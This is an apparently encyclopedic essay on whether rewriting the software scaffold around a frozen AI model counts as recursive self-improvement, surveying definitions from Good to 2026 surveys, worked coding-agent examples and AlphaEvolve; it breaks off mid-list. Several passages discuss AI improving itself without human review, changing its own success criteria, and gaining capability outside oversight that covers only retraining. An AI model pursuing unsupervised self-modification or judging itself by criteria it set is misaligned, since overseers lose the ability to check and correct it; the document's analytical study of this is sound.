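# Recursive self-improvement without retraining: whether improving the software around a fixed AI model counts, and what would make the improvement open-ended

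## Models, weights and the software around them

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. In artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase usually brings to mind an AI system that helps to train a more capable successor, which then helps to train a better one still. But an AI system can also be improved without further training. The systems that now write code or play games each combine a trained model with a good deal of ordinary software, and people or the system itself can rewrite that software while leaving the model unchanged. It is unclear whether this counts as recursive self-improvement, or how far it could go.

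### Weights, training and running a model

A language model is a large calculation. Software turns text into numbers, a network of simple units multiplies and adds those numbers layer by layer, and the result is a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. The software picks one fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the numbers that the units multiply by. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, has about 1.5 billion of them. With fixed weights, the same text yields the same probabilities, but two answers can still differ because the software can pick at random among the likely fragments.

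Training sets the weights. A training program feeds the network an example and measures the error in its prediction (the loss, L). It then calculates how L would change if each weight w moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η controls the size of the step. The program repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Later stages of training use other signals, such as human ratings or whether code passed its tests, but they also change the weights.

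Running a trained model, called inference, uses its weights without changing them. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the surrounding software sends the earlier messages through the model again with each new one. A model is frozen if nobody changes its weights during the process under discussion, though its developer may be training the next version at the same time.

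### The parts of a scaffold

A model on its own only produces text. It needs other software to open a file, run a program or look up what it did yesterday. Researchers call this software the scaffold, or harness, and the term covers everything around the model that someone can edit without training. An agent is a model and its scaffold acting in steps towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its behaviour, as an AI that plans, works through multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment with little or no human oversight. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that is more useful here, in which an agent is a set of model parameters plus a scaffold made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Tests can be part of any of these, but they should be listed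 separately because their results determine which work the agent keeps.

- Prompts are the instructions and background that the scaffold places in front of the model at each step. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, had agents repair real software bugs over several rounds. One version of the prompt included the agent's previous attempt and the tests it still failed, another included only the previous attempt, and a third included neither.
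- Memory determines how much of its own past the model sees. The official software for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, as OpenAI staff found when they looked into their models' low scores.
- Tools are programs that the model can call. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of a calculator, which helps a model with arithmetic.
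- Tests check the work. In the bug-repair experiment, the scaffold ran each project's own tests after every attempt. Such checks can themselves be wrong: the first version of the scoring software rejected repairs that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues knew to be correct on 23 of 50 tasks, and they had to fix it before they could trust any result.
- Control code is the loop that calls the model, passes its output to the tools and decides when to stop. The loop in the same experiment allowed four rounds per bug and ended early if the repair passed.

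These parts can greatly affect how well a model performs. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that keeping the model's reasoning from move to move, and summarising old messages instead of dropping them, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since measured a similar effect. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the later model GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% with a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 98.6% with one that preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. At the "low" setting the gap was wider, 17.5% against 98.0%.

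People chose the settings in both cases, so neither result is self-improvement, but they do show that a score depends on both the model and the scaffold.

### The pair (W, C)

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write the system as S = (W, C), where W is the weights and C is the scaffold. They compare W to a craftsman's hands and C to his workshop. Improving the workshop lets the same hands do more but can't make them more dexterous.

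An agent also has a temporary working state, such as the plan for the current task, the file it has just read or a half-finished calculation, which is not part of the pair. Ren and colleagues separate this state from the scaffold because the software usually discards it when the task ends. A note changes C only if the agent saves it and retrieves it for later tasks. Two systems named Reflexion and ExpeL make this kind of lasting change. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) describes them as storing lessons from earlier attempts and retrieving them during later problems, without updating the weights.

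This notation makes it easier to separate three changes that people often confuse when they talk about improving an AI system after its release.

The smallest of them is to make more attempts, or let the model reason for longer, within an unchanged setup. W and C both stay the same. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1 and k = 20 this is about 88%, a large gain without any change to the system. For p = 0 it is zero for every k. The gain is also usable only if something can pick out the successful attempt. The obvious substitute for a reliable test is a vote among several agents, but a vote fails when the agents share the same blind spots. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents built on two models from one company and found 23 of 55 tasks that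 most of the agents failed. Agents built on models from different companies might do better, but they did not test this.

Rewriting the scaffold changes the system from (W, C) to (W, C′). C′ might include another tool, a better way of retrieving notes or a different division of the task into steps. Either a person or the agent can make the change. Ren and colleagues call an update self-improvement only if the signal or edit behind it comes from the agent's own operation and the update lasts beyond the task. They say scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to undo than weight changes.

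The remaining possibility is to update the weights, which changes (W, C) to (W′, C). Ordinary retraining does this, but so do methods that operate while the system is in use. In test-time training, the software runs some training steps on the question, on similar examples it has retrieved, or on worked examples that came with the task, so the weights change slightly before the model answers. From outside, this can look much like letting the model think for longer, since both use extra computing power at the moment of use. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that reporting only the total computing power can make a gain from altered weights look like a gain from search.

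A model's weights can also be changed without training. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, gave a coding agent access to the weights of three small models and asked it to add abilities they lacked. The agent designed extra units, computed their weights directly and inserted them into the existing layers. One of these abilities, added to two of the models, was exact multiplication of numbers up to 20 digits long. The agent could run the models only on multiplication of numbers up to 6 digits long, but both altered models scored 100% on the longer numbers in the hidden test. A conventionally trained add-on with the same practice budget scored at most 2.1% on those lengths. The agent did not discover the method unaided, because its manual recorded a design that had worked in earlier sessions. It also changed other models, not the one that drove it.

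A model counts as frozen only if its original weights are unchanged and nobody adds new ones. In 54 of the 55 official sessions, every original weight stayed the same, so comparing only those weights would have shown no change in a model that had just learned to multiply.

Some projects combine these changes. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that first improves its scaffold until further changes stop helping, then updates the weights. The method in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* collects solutions that a model reached using several scaffolds and trains the model on them. This turns a change to C into a change to W, so that the model keeps the useful behaviour when the scaffolds are removed.

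### A worked example: the script that isolates tests

The most important case for what follows is when the agent rewrites C and W stays unchanged. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues briefly illustrate it with a coding agent that gets stuck on a flaky test, one that can pass or fail on the same code. The database below adds detail to their example.

1. The agent starts with an editor and a command that runs all of a project's tests. It writes a correct repair for a bug. The test that ought to confirm the repair reads from a database, and other tests leave stray records there. Whether the test passes depends on those leftovers and not on the repair. The agent sees a failure and abandons the correct code.
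2. Using the same weights as before, the model writes a short script that creates an empty database and runs that one test alone.
3. The agent saves the script where later rounds can call it. The system has gone from (W, C) to (W, C′).
4. In the next round the agent tries the abandoned repair again and checks it with the script. It passes. A faulty alternative fails. For the first time the agent can tell the two apart, and it keeps the right one.
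5. The agent moves on to further repairs that build on the first, and the script is there for those as well.

More attempts would not have achieved this. If the leftovers alone decide the result, the agent could run the old test a hundred times and learn nothing about the repair. The example depends on the test being useless until the agent isolates it. If the test were only a little unreliable, repeating it would eventually have shown whether the repair worked, and the script would only have saved time. Saving the script also matters, because if the agent had deleted it after one use, it would have finished one repair and begun the next task with the old C.

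The model had already written the correct repair in the first step, but the agent could not recognise it as correct and finish the job. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues define the reachable set as the changes an agent can produce with its present model and scaffold, and they count a change as produced only if the agent can recognise it as correct and complete the job. A sceptic could object that the agent gained nothing new, since the model had already written the text of the repair. I think the stricter definition is the right one for practical purposes, because a correct repair is of no use if the agent discards it.

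The same paper still has no principled way to separate reasoning from acquiring a tool. It acknowledges that writing a new test is ordinary reasoning about code, but running the test works like acquiring a tool. The script is also only an illustration. The study did not measure whether a rewritten scaffold enlarges what a frozen model can do, and it assumes that the model ultimately limits what the system can do.

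Agents do build tools of this sort. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code, the agent wrote a set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols, and used another, `sync_state.py`, to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Like the isolation script, this program let the agent check whether its other work was right. However, the tools were specific to each game, and ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, so the case does not show how much the tools added.

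*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers who work on software agents already use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that improve something outside a frozen model. This usage does not settle whether an agent that rewrites its own scaffold improves itself recursively or only makes better use of an unchanged model. It also leaves open what would make such improvement open-ended, meaning that it kept producing new and useful gains with no apparent fixed limit. These questions matter because an agent could become more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, without any training run, and a rule that covers only retraining would miss the change.

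## How recursive self-improvement has been defined

Recursive self-improvement has no agreed definition. Since 1965, writers have applied the term or the idea to a machine that designs a better machine, a program that rewrites its own code, and a company whose AI models do most of its research. An agent that edits the software around a fixed model fits some of these descriptions but not others.

### Machines that design better machines

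The mathematician Irving John Good gave the best-known early account of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

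Good's argument doesn't require a machine to alter itself, since each machine could build a separate one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets the argument this way, as describing a feedback process in technological development that may involve many AI agents, people and computers. Good also starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything. By contrast, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

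The weak point is the word "unquestionably", because each machine might design a slightly better one without the improvements ever adding up to much. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to address this problem in 2010. His argument requires an extendible method, meaning a way of building AI that its users can readily improve to produce more intelligent AI. It also requires what he called the proportionality thesis, which Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, summarises as the assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Under these assumptions, if a first system, AI₀, can produce a slightly more capable AI₁, repeating the step eventually leads to superintelligence.

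That assumption matters a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each system is 10% more capable than the one that designed it. After 50 generations, capability has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Now suppose the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every generation is still better than the last, but capability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. We can't determine by logic alone which of these patterns AI design would follow.

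### Programs that rewrite themselves

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

1. The initial program has one part that acts on the outside world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the program itself, the environment and the goal. A typical goal is to maximise expected future reward, u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)], where r is the reward at each step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life.
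2. The search part generates pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a proof about it.
3. It keeps going until it has proved that making a particular rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the program as it is.
4. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which can replace everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

While the machine keeps its current program, it continues searching for rewrites. It therefore rejects a rewrite with a small benefit if waiting for a better one is worth more. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and resources.

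To get this certainty, the machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove. Some are unprovable in principle, because Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic has true statements that can't be proved within it. Others have proofs that would take too long to find. Schmidhuber's design also doesn't guarantee that improvement will continue, or even begin, because the program stays the same if the search never finds a proof.

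*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term. In a series of posts in 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished the process that does the optimising from the things it produces, and he cared most about what happens to the process. Evolution has produced cats and human brains, but its products have rarely changed how evolution itself works (sexual reproduction is one of his exceptions). Scientists keep adding to knowledge with brains whose basic design stays the same. In his account, a fully self-improving AI could rewrite all of itself, including the design that does the optimising. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), he predicted that a process turned on itself in this way would either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway increase. He thought anything like the steady pace of human progress very unlikely.

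Yudkowsky also explained how a process could improve its own improver and still level off. His example was an optimising compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions that run faster. Suppose it speeds programs up by 20%, but runs out of time before finding every possible saving. When it compiles its own code, it becomes 20% faster and can do 20% more optimising in the same time. The next version is 24% faster than the original, and the one after that 24.8%. Each gain g over the original leads to a new gain of 0.2(1 + g), and the series never passes 25%. He made a similar point with EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's 1980s program, whose rules of thumb could modify other rules, including the rules for modifying rules. Even with Lenat helping to prune the rules, the program ran out of useful changes.

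Yampolskiy sorts these ideas into three levels. Self-modification changes the code without making the program better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. Self-improvement makes the program better at its work, usually with quickly diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better". Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory doesn't, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself. He calls the process indirect when people and AI improve AI together, and he doubts that "self-improvement" is the right word if the people aren't enhanced too.

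Yampolskiy gives the most demanding of the early definitions. He writes that true recursive self-improvement would avoid diminishing returns and that the improvements would become more substantial over time. However, he later proposes classifying such systems by how many improvements they can make. His most trivial case is a system that makes only one fundamental improvement, even though such a system would not meet his definition.

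### What the term means in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were using the term "recursive self-improvement" for their own work. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press report in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, September 2026) that the leading companies define it differently. Some count any case in which AI feeds into improving models, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously. Under the looser definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

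Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* connects the phrase "full recursive self-improvement" with systems that can fully build their own successors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) likewise describes an AI that designs and creates a better AI, which then creates an even better one. This description is close to Good's, but it doesn't require the first machine to surpass everyone at everything.

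The companies mostly measure progress by how much of the work AI does. According to the Los Angeles Times article, Anthropic said in September that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. It said it does not yet know how to safely reach "aligned, full RSI". Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it", though people are still involved.

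These figures don't measure whether each model is better than the last at making the next one. A company could automate all of its research and still see its gains shrink from one model to the next. Keeping people in the process may not weaken the feedback much. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole research operation as the system that improves. It notes that the operation's loop can be largely closed with many people still taking part, provided they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently.

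Others reserve the term for systems that improve themselves without people directing or checking the work. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher, Yang, who says that current work is not yet genuine recursive self-improvement, because humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and developers must check the results line by line. He says a genuine system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the rest.

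An online discussion of the term distinguished between "easy" and "hard" versions. In the easy version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the hard version, an AI makes itself more efficient by changing something other than its weight values, while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. The example was a language model that replaces one kind of internal layer with another and somehow survives the change. One participant couldn't see how creating a new version of oneself differed from creating a successor. The reply was that a successor starts from scratch, whereas a new version keeps everything the old one had learned.

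*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers on methods with names like "self-refine" and "self-evolve". It sorts them by what the system improves and by how much people are involved in validating the result. A person may review each change, audit the outcomes of automatic checks, or take no part. The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external standard. The evaluator is whatever decides whether a change is an improvement, such as a test suite, a benchmark, another model or a person. The survey places nearly all the papers on the bounded side, but a single person classified them, partly with keyword rules.

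This division differs from Yampolskiy's. He would count an agent as recursive if it rewrites its own method of improvement and gets better at improving as a result. Chen and colleagues would call the same agent bounded if its results are still measured against a fixed benchmark. Their open-ended category has a problem, because a system that changes its own criteria can rate itself as better without being better at anything else.

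Duan and colleagues' *The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, ranks systems from Level 1 to Level 5 instead of drawing a single dividing line. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes Level 1 as carrying out improvements, Level 2 as choosing a strategy for them, and Level 3 as acquiring the experience to learn from. Level 5 is improving the improvement process itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people lead the work at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to address them. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans, because the handover is gradual.

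### Five tests

The definitions disagree on five points, and each can serve as a test for a particular case.

- What changes? It may be a successor, the system's own code, its weights or the process that improves it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) adds that the system must keep the change and use the revised version in later work.
- Is the change an improvement? Schmidhuber demands a proof. Most current systems rely on a benchmark or a set of tests, and the answer is only as good as the evaluator.
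- Does it improve the improver? A system can get better at its tasks and stay exactly as good, or as bad, at finding the next change.
- Who carries it out? The AI may do everything, or people may choose the goals, check the results or write some of the code.
- Does it continue? One successful round says little about the tenth.

The table applies these tests to the definitions. "Open" means that the definition, as stated, would accept either answer.

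| Definition | What changes | Must it be better? | Must the improver improve? | Who carries it out | Must it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A new machine | Yes | Implied, since design is one of its skills | The machine | Yes |
| Schmidhuber | Any part of its own software | Yes, with proof | Allowed | The machine | No |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Its own design as an optimiser | Yes | Yes | The AI | No, it may flatline |
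| Chalmers | A successor | Yes | Yes, in proportion | People at first, then AI | Yes |
| Yampolskiy | Its own code or a different system | Yes | Yes | AI alone, or AI with others | Yes, with growing gains |
| Loosest company usage | The next model | Yes | Open | People with some help from AI | Open |
| Anthropic, "full" version | A successor | Implied | Open | AI | Open |
| "Easy" version | Another AI | Yes | Open | AI researchers | Open |
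| "Hard" version | More than its weight values | Yes | Open | The AI | Open |
| Chen and colleagues, open-ended | The system and its criteria or machinery of improvement | By no fixed standard | It must change | AI, without human review | Yes, in principle |
| Duan and colleagues, Level 5 | The improvement process | Yes | Yes | Mostly AI | Open |

The effect on the improver is the hardest of these to establish. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a robotics paper, defines it unusually carefully. It writes L for a learning system, P for the procedure that improves it and J for a score. The changed system L′ acts better than L if J(L′) > J(L). The changed procedure P′ is better than P only if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)) when both start from the same system L₀ with the same resources.

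Without a common starting point, final scores alone can make an agent appear to be getting better at improving itself when the procedure has not changed. For example, a procedure that adds ten points in every round would take an agent from 40 to 50 and then to 60. The second round ends higher than the first only because it started higher.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) considers an improver changed only if its mechanism changes, for instance in its objective, its update rule or the way it selects candidates, and the change carries over to later rounds. It treats the updates that an existing mechanism makes as normal operation, even when they alter components that only the improvement process uses. A changed mechanism may still be no better than the old one, so *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades the evidence on four levels: adaptation to a single task (L0), a lasting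 gain in capability (L1), a revised process that later rounds inherit (L2) and a verified gain in the improver (L3).

The same script for isolating a flaky test, from the worked example above, can make the agent better at repairing software or also better at improving itself, depending on how the agent uses it. If the agent uses the script only to repair other people's software, it gets better only at that. If it also uses the script to check changes to its own scaffold, and picks better changes as a result, it gets better at improving itself.

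### Whether any definition requires new weights

None of the definitions in the table requires the weights to change. Schmidhuber allows any software to be rewritten, which would include weights. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy wrote about source code and design. Yampolskiy gives programs that tune their own parameters as examples of ordinary self-improvement, because tuning is unlikely to produce a fundamentally more capable algorithm.

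The "hard" version explicitly requires more than new weight values. It was meant to describe changes to the network's internal structure, which stays the same in a frozen model. But its literal wording might also cover an agent that rewrites its scaffold to use less computing power while keeping its memories and goals, if the scaffold is part of the agent's self.

Definitions that involve a successor usually imply new weights, because companies currently build the next model by training it. The definitions themselves don't require new weights, and Good's argument would apply equally to machines without weights.

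The closest thing to a requirement comes from a critic, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London. He told Live Science that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. He was arguing that recursive self-improvement is impractical. Used as a definition, his condition would exclude every frozen model and also the Gödel machine, which runs on fixed hardware.

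A system with a frozen model can fail to qualify as recursive self-improvement for reasons other than its fixed weights. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes a loop in which a model repeatedly revises a robot skill while its weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosing faults all stay fixed. The paper states that the recursion applies to the skill and not to the system that writes it, and it does not claim Level 5. The loop fails the test of improving the improver, and training the model would help only if the new weights made it better at revising skills.

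STOP, a system from 2024, comes closer, although its model's weights are also frozen. *Dalek* (2026) describes it as a minimal form of recursive self-improvement, in which a program that improves other programs receives its own code as input. The improver itself therefore changes. To exclude STOP because the weights stay fixed, one would have to argue that the program around the model is not part of the system's self.

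## Whether the scaffold is part of the self that improves

The argument for counting scaffold changes as recursive self-improvement has three premises and a conclusion.

1. What acts is the whole agent, the model together with its scaffold.
2. When the agent rewrites its scaffold, it changes part of itself.
3. The changed agent is better at making the next change.
4. Therefore the agent improves itself recursively.

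The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is mostly about where to draw a boundary. The other two are factual claims about a particular agent, and they can be false even if everyone agrees on the boundary.

### The three premises

Ren and colleagues give a reason to accept the first premise. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can't work towards a goal over many steps until a scaffold gives it memory and a way to act. They write the agent's behaviour as π(A | X), the probability that it takes action A when its working state is X, and this probability depends on both the weights and the scaffold. The ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with this, since the same model's score depended heavily on its harness. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its power supply, which nobody counts as part of the agent, so the first premise needs more support than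 the scaffold's influence on behaviour.

The second premise requires the agent to have made the change. Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. An agent can produce examples, scores or critiques that a separate training procedure uses to adjust the weights, or it can edit its own setup directly, such as a prompt, a tool or its control code. An agent that edits its scaffold therefore does more of the changing itself than a model whose outputs feed a training program. This is a difficulty for the view that only changes to the weights count as self-improvement. In practice an agent may edit a copy of its code rather than the running version, but this still changes the agent if the next round starts from the copy.

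People tend to assume the third premise without checking it. A 2026 blog post about agent harnesses, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing power revising the harness around a model called Kimi K3. The model solved 69 of 89 tasks before the revisions and 79 after. That result doesn't show whether the revised system was any better at finding its next revision.

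### Whether the model does all the thinking

A sceptic can reject the first premise by saying that the model does the thinking and the scaffold is only a tool. On this view, a better scaffold doesn't make the model cleverer, just as a better notebook doesn't make its owner cleverer.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. They start with Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape takes about a second in the imagination and about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same rotation, we would call that rotation part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers conclude that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would count it as thinking without hesitation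 had it happened inside.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. To see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They add a Twin Otto, whose brain and body are identical to Otto's but who has written down 51st Street by mistake and walks there. Two agents with identical weights but different saved notes are in the same position as the two Ottos, and explaining why they act differently requires mentioning the notes.

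Clark and Chalmers themselves raise the main objection, that real mental processes belong to a constant core that a person brings to every task, and anything detachable is an extra. In an AI agent, the core would presumably be the frozen model. They grant that the brain is a package worth studying in its own right, but reply that what matters is a reliable connection, and that most reliable connections merely happen to lie inside the skull. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga also temporarily loses some of her abilities when she sleeps or drinks.

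This reply works at least as well for agents. Otto can still walk and talk without his notebook, but a model can't take a second step without control code. It is also less clear which part of an agent stays constant. The blog post describes DeepSeek Harness, a system in which the model, the tools and the control loop are all replaceable plug-ins. An operator could keep an agent's memory and tools for years while changing the model several times.

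Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case to help decide which of the things a person uses are part of the person. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it earlier. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. An agent's control code meets the first three, because it runs at every step. A saved note meets them only if the scaffold retrieves it when it matters and the model acts on it. A web page that the agent reads once fails, as Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail for most people. The power supply fails for a different reason. It resembles the blood supply to the brain, which we wouldn't call thinking even though it is inside the head.

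The philosopher Brie Gertler divides the theory into a claim that processing can take place outside the brain, for example in a calculator that someone always carries, and a more contentious claim that particular beliefs can lie outside it too. The argument about scaffolds needs only the first claim, so it doesn't depend on whether an agent believes what is in its memory file.

This is partly a choice about words. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge the same about "belief", and argue that we should use the word in whatever way explains the most. Salvaggio, who asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, similarly suggests that drawing a system's boundaries helps us understand what it can do. The first premise holds up well by that standard, because predicting what an agent will be able to do next month requires knowing about its tools and memory as well as its weights.

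But the comparison doesn't establish recursion. If Otto writes down a hundred more addresses, he knows more, and on Clark and Chalmers's view he has changed part of himself, but he is no better at keeping a notebook. He improves in the way the third premise requires only if the change also makes his later additions better, as it would if he invented an index that helped him find and correct old entries.

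### What a broad definition lets in

A definition of the self broad enough to include the scaffold may also make "recursive self-improvement" too broad a term to be much use in describing AI. Peter Bentley, who thinks a system can't recursively self-improve without better training and hardware, also told Live Science that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades. His examples were evolutionary computation, in which a program varies candidate solutions and keeps the best, and reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. The broader definition might also cover a compiler that speeds up its own code, or a research institute that uses its grants to hire better researchers and buy better instruments.

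A narrower requirement, which excludes many of them, is that the part that changes must help to find, make or check the next change. The change counts as an improvement in that part only if it also makes later changes better.

For a similar reason, Ren and colleagues classify some early programs as learning systems rather than fully self-improving ones. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, a simple neural network, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 both got better through feedback, but the rules by which they learned stayed fixed. An ordinary evolutionary program doesn't qualify either, because it varies and selects its thousandth generation of solutions by the same method as its first. Schmidhuber proposed in 1987 that evolution also act on the learning procedures that produced the solutions. Bentley is right that the idea is old, but his two examples don't satisfy the requirement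 in their basic forms.

The compiler satisfies it because it speeds up its own code, even though its gains level off in Yudkowsky's example. The research institute can satisfy it too, if its new staff are better at choosing the next staff and instruments, but then the self that improves consists mostly of people. It seems better to accept both cases than to invent a condition just to exclude them, since a process can be recursive without improving very far.

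The requirement also makes the dispute over the boundary less important. An agent that uses the script for isolating tests to check changes to its own scaffold can choose better changes, even if the script is only a tool. A sceptic can still say, correctly, that the model hasn't improved, but the model was always using the scaffold to make the improvements.

Ren and colleagues describe how recursive self-improvement can happen within a scaffold. Some skills, such as a saved routine for gathering wood in a game, act on a task. Others change the agent's own configuration, for instance by writing a tool or reorganising the memory. The agent can store these skills in the same scaffold they modify, so it can also improve the skills it uses to improve itself.

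The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a recursive system must also raise the standard by which it judges its changes, while keeping that standard honest, and that no public system does so. That requirement is sensible for open-ended improvement but too strict as a test of recursion. The self-compiling compiler gets better at improving its own code even though its measure of success, running speed, stays the same.

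### Applying the requirement

If an agent stores validated findings between runs, whether that memory is part of the improver depends on what the findings are about. A note that a certain project's tests leave stray records in the database helps the agent with that project. But if the agent notes that raising the number of retries in its own control code made no difference, it can skip that change when it next tries to improve itself, so the memory has become part of the improver. The agent also has to benefit from what it stores. In many scenarios in PAST-Bench, a benchmark of whether stored experience helps in later episodes, turning memory on doesn't help, according to the same blog post.

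A person running a prompt optimiser doesn't meet the requirement that the improver itself gets better. The optimiser is a program that tries many wordings of an agent's prompt and keeps the one that scores best. The agent improves, but the optimiser doesn't get better at searching. This would still be true if an AI ran the optimiser instead of a person. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the Terminal-Bench benchmark from 47% to 57% by adjusting the harness by hand. The 17-hour run with Kimi K3 later used the same method with an agent in charge. The Kimi K3 run has a better claim to be called self-improvement, at least if the agent was revising its own harness, but neither case shows that the improver got better at making improvements. The prompt optimiser would qualify if it also rewrote its own instructions and found better prompts as a result.

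An agent that rewrites its own code-editing tools is the clearest example of a scaffold change that can qualify, because the agent uses the improved tools to make its next changes. Suppose its editing tool replaces a piece of text wherever it finds a match, and sometimes changes the wrong line. The agent uses this tool to write a better one, which requires a line number and doesn't save code that won't run. When the agent next edits its scaffold, it uses the new tool and breaks less, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Several agents have rewritten their own code in roughly this way, but whether they became better at improving themselves has to be measured. A better editing tool mainly helps an agent carry out changes the model can already think of, so the benefit may run out quickly if the agent is short of good ideas.

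Whether a model that updates its own weights counts depends on what the new weights do next. The perceptron changed its weights too, and it doesn't count. If a language model writes its own training examples, and a fixed program trains the model on them, the new weights will write the next set of examples. Part of the improver has therefore changed, even though researchers still choose the goal, the training rule and the tests. The new weights may write better or worse examples, and a higher score on ordinary tasks doesn't show which. Ren and colleagues describe designs that go further, dating back to Schmidhuber's work in 1993, in which a network learns to modify its own weights while it runs, so its way of learning changes too.

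The requirement therefore applies equally to weights and scaffolds. A change to either may or may not make the system better at making further improvements.

### AlphaEvolve and the models it helps to train

A frozen model can also improve the code that trains its successor. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, did this for Google's Gemini models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change and writes a function that scores the results. The software then repeats a loop:

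1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
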